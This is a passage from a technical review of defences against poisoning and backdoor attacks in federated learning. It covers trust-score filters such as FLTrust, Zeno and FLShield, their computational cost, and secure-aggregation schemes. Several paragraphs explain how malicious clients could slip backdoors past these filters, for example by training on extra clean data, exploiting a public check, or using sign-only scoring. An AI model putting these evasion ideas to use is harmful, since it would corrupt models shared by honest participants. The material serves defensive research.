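The malicious clients in this study also reversed the signs of updates, which visibly damages performance on clean data. On the first dataset, FLTrust repaired most of that damage with its trust scores, raising macro-F1 (performance averaged over all classes) from 0.30 under plain averaging to 0.63. In the same runs, the backdoor's success rate on triggered data barely changed.

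Larger triggers made the backdoor much more successful. At a magnitude of 0.5, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 23 per cent under FLTrust. At 2 or more, it almost always succeeded under both. This is partly because strong triggers are easier to learn. Another possible reason follows from the splitting argument. A record with a weak trigger resembles clean records, so a model that learns to misclassify it also makes mistakes on clean ones, which affects the scores. A strong trigger makes the record very different from any clean one, so the model can learn to misclassify it with fewer such mistakes.

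These experiments ran for only three to five rounds of training, and the results varied a lot between runs. They cannot show what would happen over hundreds of rounds, but they do show that a large, disjoint and clean root dataset is not enough by itself.

FLTrust's better results in *Federated Art Chase* may be partly due to the paper's set-up, in which clients trained only the last layer of the network. The frozen layers had never been trained to detect a trigger, which constrains b much more than in a network that the clients train from scratch.

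### A loss-based test that worked

The tests of Zeno, Zeno++ and BANT all used untargeted attacks, so the best evidence on how loss-based scores handle backdoors comes from FLShield, in which clients measure the loss of blended updates. Kabir and colleagues tested it against edge-case backdoors on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 8.7 per cent when the server removed every malicious update by hand. It succeeded 9.2 and 7.7 per cent of the time against FLShield's two versions, about the same as with perfect removal.

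This seems to refute the splitting argument, since the validators had only clean data. Kabir and colleagues attribute the result to poisoned examples taking up room in the training batch. A client that uses part of each batch for the backdoor learns less about the ordinary task, so its update lowers the clean loss by less than an honest client's does. The malicious blends therefore end up in the half that FLShield discards. In terms of the split, FLShield detects a weak t, not the presence of b.

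In a test that varied the number of poisoned examples per batch, malicious blends ranked in the top half when there were very few. But with fewer than eight per batch, the backdoor did not work even without a defence. At four, it succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time.

This explanation holds as long as malicious clients do no more work than honest ones. A client that trained on extra clean data, or for longer, could make up the shortfall in t and keep its backdoor. The filter also has to reject half of all blends to catch the slightly weaker ones, so it rejects honest clients who learn slowly too.

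### Finer scores and combined tests

Several refinements are meant to make clean-data scores more sensitive. Measuring the loss for each class works well when the attack damages a whole class. Kabir and colleagues compared it with per-class accuracy under an attack that relabelled one class as another. When they measured accuracy, 26 per cent of the malicious blends passed, and the final model recognised only 25 per cent of the images in the attacked class. When they measured loss, none passed and the model recognised 89 per cent.

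Checking each class separately doesn't help detect a backdoor triggered by a rare input within a class. If planes make up 10 per cent of all images and Southwest planes make up 0.1 per cent, about 1 per cent of planes are Southwest planes. Ten of the 100 root images would be planes, and the chance that at least one of them is a Southwest plane is only about 10 per cent.

Prediction entropy, the measure of model uncertainty that SD-CSFL uses, has the same limitation because the server computes it on clean images. This is consistent with SD-CSFL's difficulty defending against A3FL when many clients were malicious.

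Combining several scores helps only if they measure different things. Tusar and Sazid's RepGuard combines how closely a client's model matches a trusted one in its internal representations, how closely it matches in its outputs, and how accurate it is on the root dataset. Against weak triggers, the backdoor's success rate was 0.10 with RepGuard and 0.23 with FLTrust. Against strong triggers, the backdoor succeeded 97 per cent of the time with RepGuard, which was no better than plain averaging. All three scores are computed on clean data, so none of them measures how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

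Tusar and Sazid then gave the server the attacker's trigger. The server applied it to its own records and marked down any client whose model called them harmless. With a moderate trigger, this cut the backdoor's success rate against RepGuard from 0.49 to 0.12 without lowering accuracy. No real server would have that information, and Tusar and Sazid argue that much of the success earlier papers reported depended on it. Adding noise for privacy was no substitute for knowing the trigger. At a strict setting, which lowered macro-F1 by only about 0.03, the backdoor still succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

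A server can also test client models on inputs far from the normal data. BackdoorIndicator, one of the defences that Dao and colleagues tested, uses unrelated images to train the global model on an extra task, then checks how the clients' models have changed on that task. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 99 per cent of the updates with an edge-case backdoor, but only 14 per cent of the updates it flagged were malicious, so it was rejecting nearly every client's update.

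*MARS* (2025) reports a much better balance for a defence that estimates how malicious each client's model is. Against Chameleon, a backdoor built to last after the attackers have left, it identified 99 per cent of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of the honest ones. The attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 11 per cent under *MARS*, while an unattacked model gave the attacker's answer 10 per cent of the time. A server could run such a test alongside FLTrust and leave the trust scores to deal with damage to the ordinary task.

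## What does scoring cost, and can it work on encrypted updates?

Plain averaging takes little computation, and the server never has to see an individual update. Scoring requires the server to run the model on its root dataset and read each client's update.

### The server's work in each round

With 20 clients and a batch of four images, Zeno's server tests 21 models, including the current one, which takes 84 loss evaluations. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 190 pairwise distances that Krum computes for 20 clients, because both kinds of work grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This comparison understates Zeno's work. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, so one loss evaluation takes far more multiplications than one distance. Growth rates are a safer comparison. Doubling the number of clients doubles Zeno's work and quadruples Krum's.

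Zeno++ computes gradients on the server instead of testing models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server computed 128 gradients after every ten accepted updates, or 12.8 per accepted update. In FLTrust, the server does one client's worth of training per round, however many clients there are.

The table applies these counts to 100 clients. It assumes 100 root images for leave-one-out rejection (ERR and LFR) and batches of 4 for Zeno, 128 for Zeno++ and 32 for FLTrust. For Zeno++, a round means 100 accepted updates with one refresh of the server's gradient.

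| Method | Work on the root dataset, m clients | Work on the updates | Total for 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out rejection | Tests m + 1 models on every root example | Combines the updates m + 2 times | 10,100 loss evaluations |
| Zeno | Tests m + 1 models on one small batch | Sorts the scores, averages the best | 404 loss evaluations |
| Zeno++ | One batch gradient | One inner product and one length per update | 128 gradients |
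| FLTrust | One client's training | One inner product and one length per update | 32 gradients |
| Krum, for comparison | None | m(m − 1)/2 distances | 4,950 distances |

A gradient costs two or three times as much as a loss evaluation, so only leave-one-out rejection is expensive for a small network.

With billions of weights, storage matters as much as arithmetic. At two bytes per weight, an update to a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, and 100 updates take 1.4 terabytes. With FLTrust, the server can compute the reference first, then add each weighted update to a running total as it arrives and delete it. Zeno draws its batch only after the last update has arrived, so the server must keep all the updates and then load 100 different models in turn. However, FLTrust needs a server that can train the full model, while plain averaging does not.

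Clients often avoid sending such large updates by training only adapters, small layers added to a frozen model. One common design represents the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. If these are eight numbers wide, the client sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and FLTrust's inner products take 1/256 as much computation. Adapters also solve Zeno's storage problem, because the server keeps one copy of the frozen model and swaps adapters, but every loss evaluation still runs through all 7 billion weights. If clients train only the last layer, however, the server can run the frozen layers once on its batch, save the results and test each client's last layer on them with almost no extra computation.

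### What secure aggregation hides

Every score described so far requires the server to read individual updates, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. If a client trains on one example, the gradient for each weight in the network's first layer is an input value times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias (the layer's constant term) is the error signal alone. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input value exactly. Larger batches make this recovery less exact, but *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients and others that determine whether a particular record was in a client's dataset.

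Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 1, 2 and 3, and their pairwise numbers are 40, 7 and 15. They send 1 + 40 + 7 = 48, 2 − 40 + 15 = −23 and 3 − 7 − 15 = −19. The server sees three individually meaningless numbers that add up to 6, the correct total.

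The server cannot compute a cosine similarity or a drop in loss from encrypted values such as 48 or −23, but it can still test the combined model, as BaFFLe's voters do.

### Clients that prove their updates are acceptable

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021; published at CCS 2022), clients check one another's updates without seeing them.

1. The server publishes a check as a formula made of additions and multiplications. For Zeno++, it publishes its own gradient and the three constants in the acceptance test.
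2. Each client splits its update into shares, one per client. The shares are points on a random curve whose value at zero is the secret. If the secret is 5 and the curve is the line 5 + 3x, the shares are 8, 11 and 14. One share reveals nothing, while any two determine the line and so the 5. Curves of higher degree protect against more colluding clients.
3. The client also sends shares of a proof, a polynomial that encodes the result of every multiplication in the check.
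4. The other clients test the proof at a random point that the server picks, working only on shares. A false proof passes about once in a trillion attempts.
5. The clients add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the sum.

The server, even if malicious, learns only that sum and which clients passed. Malicious clients can send wrong shares while checking others, and the server can correct for this only if they make up less than a third of all clients. With 100 clients, the limit is 32. EIFFeL adds privacy but introduces this limit, which Zeno++ by itself does not have.

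The time and traffic grow in proportion to the number of parameters and with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds and 13 megabytes per client for 1,000 parameters, and 20.5 seconds and 132 megabytes for 10,000. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed the updates by random projection, which multiplies them by a random matrix and roughly preserves lengths and angles. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the checks worked about as well as without encryption. On CIFAR-10, compressing 273,000 parameters to 10,000 lowered accuracy by about 7 per cent. Without compression, the same scaling implies that a round would take about nine minutes and 3.6 gigabytes per client.

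The check must also be public before clients write their proofs, so a malicious client in EIFFeL can search in advance for the most harmful update that still passes. Zeno, by contrast, keeps its batch secret until the updates have arrived. None of the seven attacks in the tests exploited this weakness. EIFFeL can also only check each update on its own, which suits Zeno++ and AFLGuard's distance test but rules out Zeno's ranking.

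*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related scheme, in which each client sends the cosine similarity between its model and a benchmark model on the server, along with a proof that it computed the similarity correctly. The proofs are zk-SNARKs, a general-purpose kind that is about a thousand times slower than EIFFeL's, according to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. The scheme compares whole models instead of updates, which weakens the score. If the model has length 100 and the updates have length 1, an honest client and one that reverses its update both score above 0.999.

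### Splitting the work between servers

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) runs FLTrust on two servers. Each client hides its update under a random mask that neither server can remove alone. One server holds the root dataset and learns only the length and cosine of each update. It sends the resulting weights to the other server, which combines the updates. Both servers must follow the protocol and not collude.

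Computing cosines under encryption creates most of the overhead, so Qin and colleagues shrink the updates with a random projection for that step but combine them at full size. This cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17 compared with their own uncompressed version. Accuracy stayed comparable to that of unencrypted training with up to 40 per cent malicious clients, even when the projection shrank updates 10,000-fold.

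Such strong compression works only if honest clients' cosines are fairly large. Projecting an update to k numbers adds a random error of about 1/√k to each cosine, so compressing an update with 11 million parameters to 1,100 numbers gives an error of about 0.03. That error is small relative to a cosine of 0.4 but larger than a cosine of 0.01, and if honest cosines were that small, FLTrust would set the weights of many honest clients to zero at random. Clients also must not learn the projection matrix, because an attacker who knew it could add a harmful component that the matrix maps to zero, leaving the measured length and cosine unchanged.

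Small shortcuts in such protocols can leak a lot of information. Qin and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for adding the same mask to every parameter, which leaves the differences between parameters visible. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) identifies privacy problems in earlier encrypted checks of length and cosine similarity, and fixes them by adding random noise and splitting the key in two.

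Kasyap and colleagues' system needs only one honest server out of two or more. Clients encrypt their updates under a joint key, and the servers compute scores on the encrypted data, multiplied by a secret random number that is the same for every client. The servers then decrypt these masked scores and sort and filter them unencrypted, which takes much less computation. Because every score is multiplied by the same number, the ratios between scores don't change, and FLTrust's weights depend only on those ratios. The servers can therefore see how clients' scores compare, but not the updates. Clients can also verify that the servers applied the rule correctly. Kasyap and colleagues report running times up to 100 times shorter than those of Prio and 10 times shorter than those of ELSA, two earlier systems that also split trust between servers. These comparisons do not measure the overhead relative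 to unencrypted FLTrust.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider a second server unrealistic for a company such as Meta, because an independent organisation would have to do as much work as the company on a model it has no interest in. A group of hospitals could more easily find two members willing to do the work.

### One server and a polynomial

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) proposed ByITFL, a single-server version of FLTrust. The clients hold shares of one another's updates and compute the weighted average on the shares, so the server sees only the result. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) simplified the trust score and added LoByITFL, a variant with lower overhead. Faster computers cannot break the secrecy,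 because it does not rely on any problem being hard to compute.

With 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, ByITFL protects updates only if at most 3 clients pool their information with the server, while LoByITFL allows up to 29. Each client's traffic grows with the cube of the number of clients in ByITFL, but only in proportion to that number in LoByITFL. However, LoByITFL needs a trusted third party to hand out random numbers before training starts. In both, the server sends its reference update to every client. Attackers can use this update to exploit errors in the reference, and it can leak the root examples in the same way that a client's update leaks its data.

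Secret shares allow only addition and multiplication, but FLTrust's trust score needs a comparison to set negative cosines to zero. Xia and colleagues replace this comparison with a cubic polynomial, h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014.

| Cosine | FLTrust's trust score | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.012 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.000 |
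| −1 | 0 | −0.076 |

The small negative weight at a cosine of −1 does no harm, because it flips a reversed update back to its original direction. But cosines near zero are a problem. In a network where honest cosines are around 0.01, a client that reverses its update gets about three quarters of an honest client's weight, and the method is close to plain averaging.

Xia and colleagues tested the polynomial with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, using unevenly distributed data and 100 root examples. Every row of the table except the last gives accuracy in per cent. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.9% on CIFAR-10. In the Min-Max attack, malicious clients make their updates deviate as much as possible while keeping them no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

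| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | CIFAR-10, FLTrust | CIFAR-10, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 86.8 | 88.1 | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| Min-Max | 83.5 | 88.3 | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| A Little Is Enough | 42.4 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 30.1 |
| Adapted to each method | 87.0 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| Scaled backdoor, success rate | 99.8 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 95.6 |

The polynomial often did slightly better than FLTrust, so cryptography did not reduce robustness much here. However, the server has a safeguard that reverses the combined update if it points away from the reference, and on CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy under the attack designed for Krum from 58.8 to 17.9 per cent.

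In the last row, FLTrust does worse against the scaled backdoor, with or without encryption, than it did in the original tests by Cao and colleagues, where the attack almost never succeeded. Xia and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Rounding is another approximation, needed because shares work on whole numbers. Each client scales its update to length 1 and rounds every entry at random to a multiple of 1/1,024. The server excludes clients whose rounded update has a squared length more than 2 per cent away from 1. Random rounding alone adds about 1.6 per cent to the squared length for 100,000 parameters and 16 per cent for a million, if the entries are of similar size. Larger networks would therefore need finer rounding to keep the server from excluding honest clients.

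The crudest option is to send only the sign of each parameter's change, using one bit per parameter, and to score a client by counting how many signs match the reference. For updates with bell-shaped values, this hardly changes FLTrust's weights. For example, cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.26 and 0.06, which have almost the same ratio. But an attacker can exploit the fact that signs omit the size of each change. If the reference is (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a malicious client sends (−3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the true cosine is −0.99 and FLTrust ignores the update. With signs only, three of the four match and the cosine is 0.5, so FLTrust includes the update in the average even though it reverses the change to the most important parameter.
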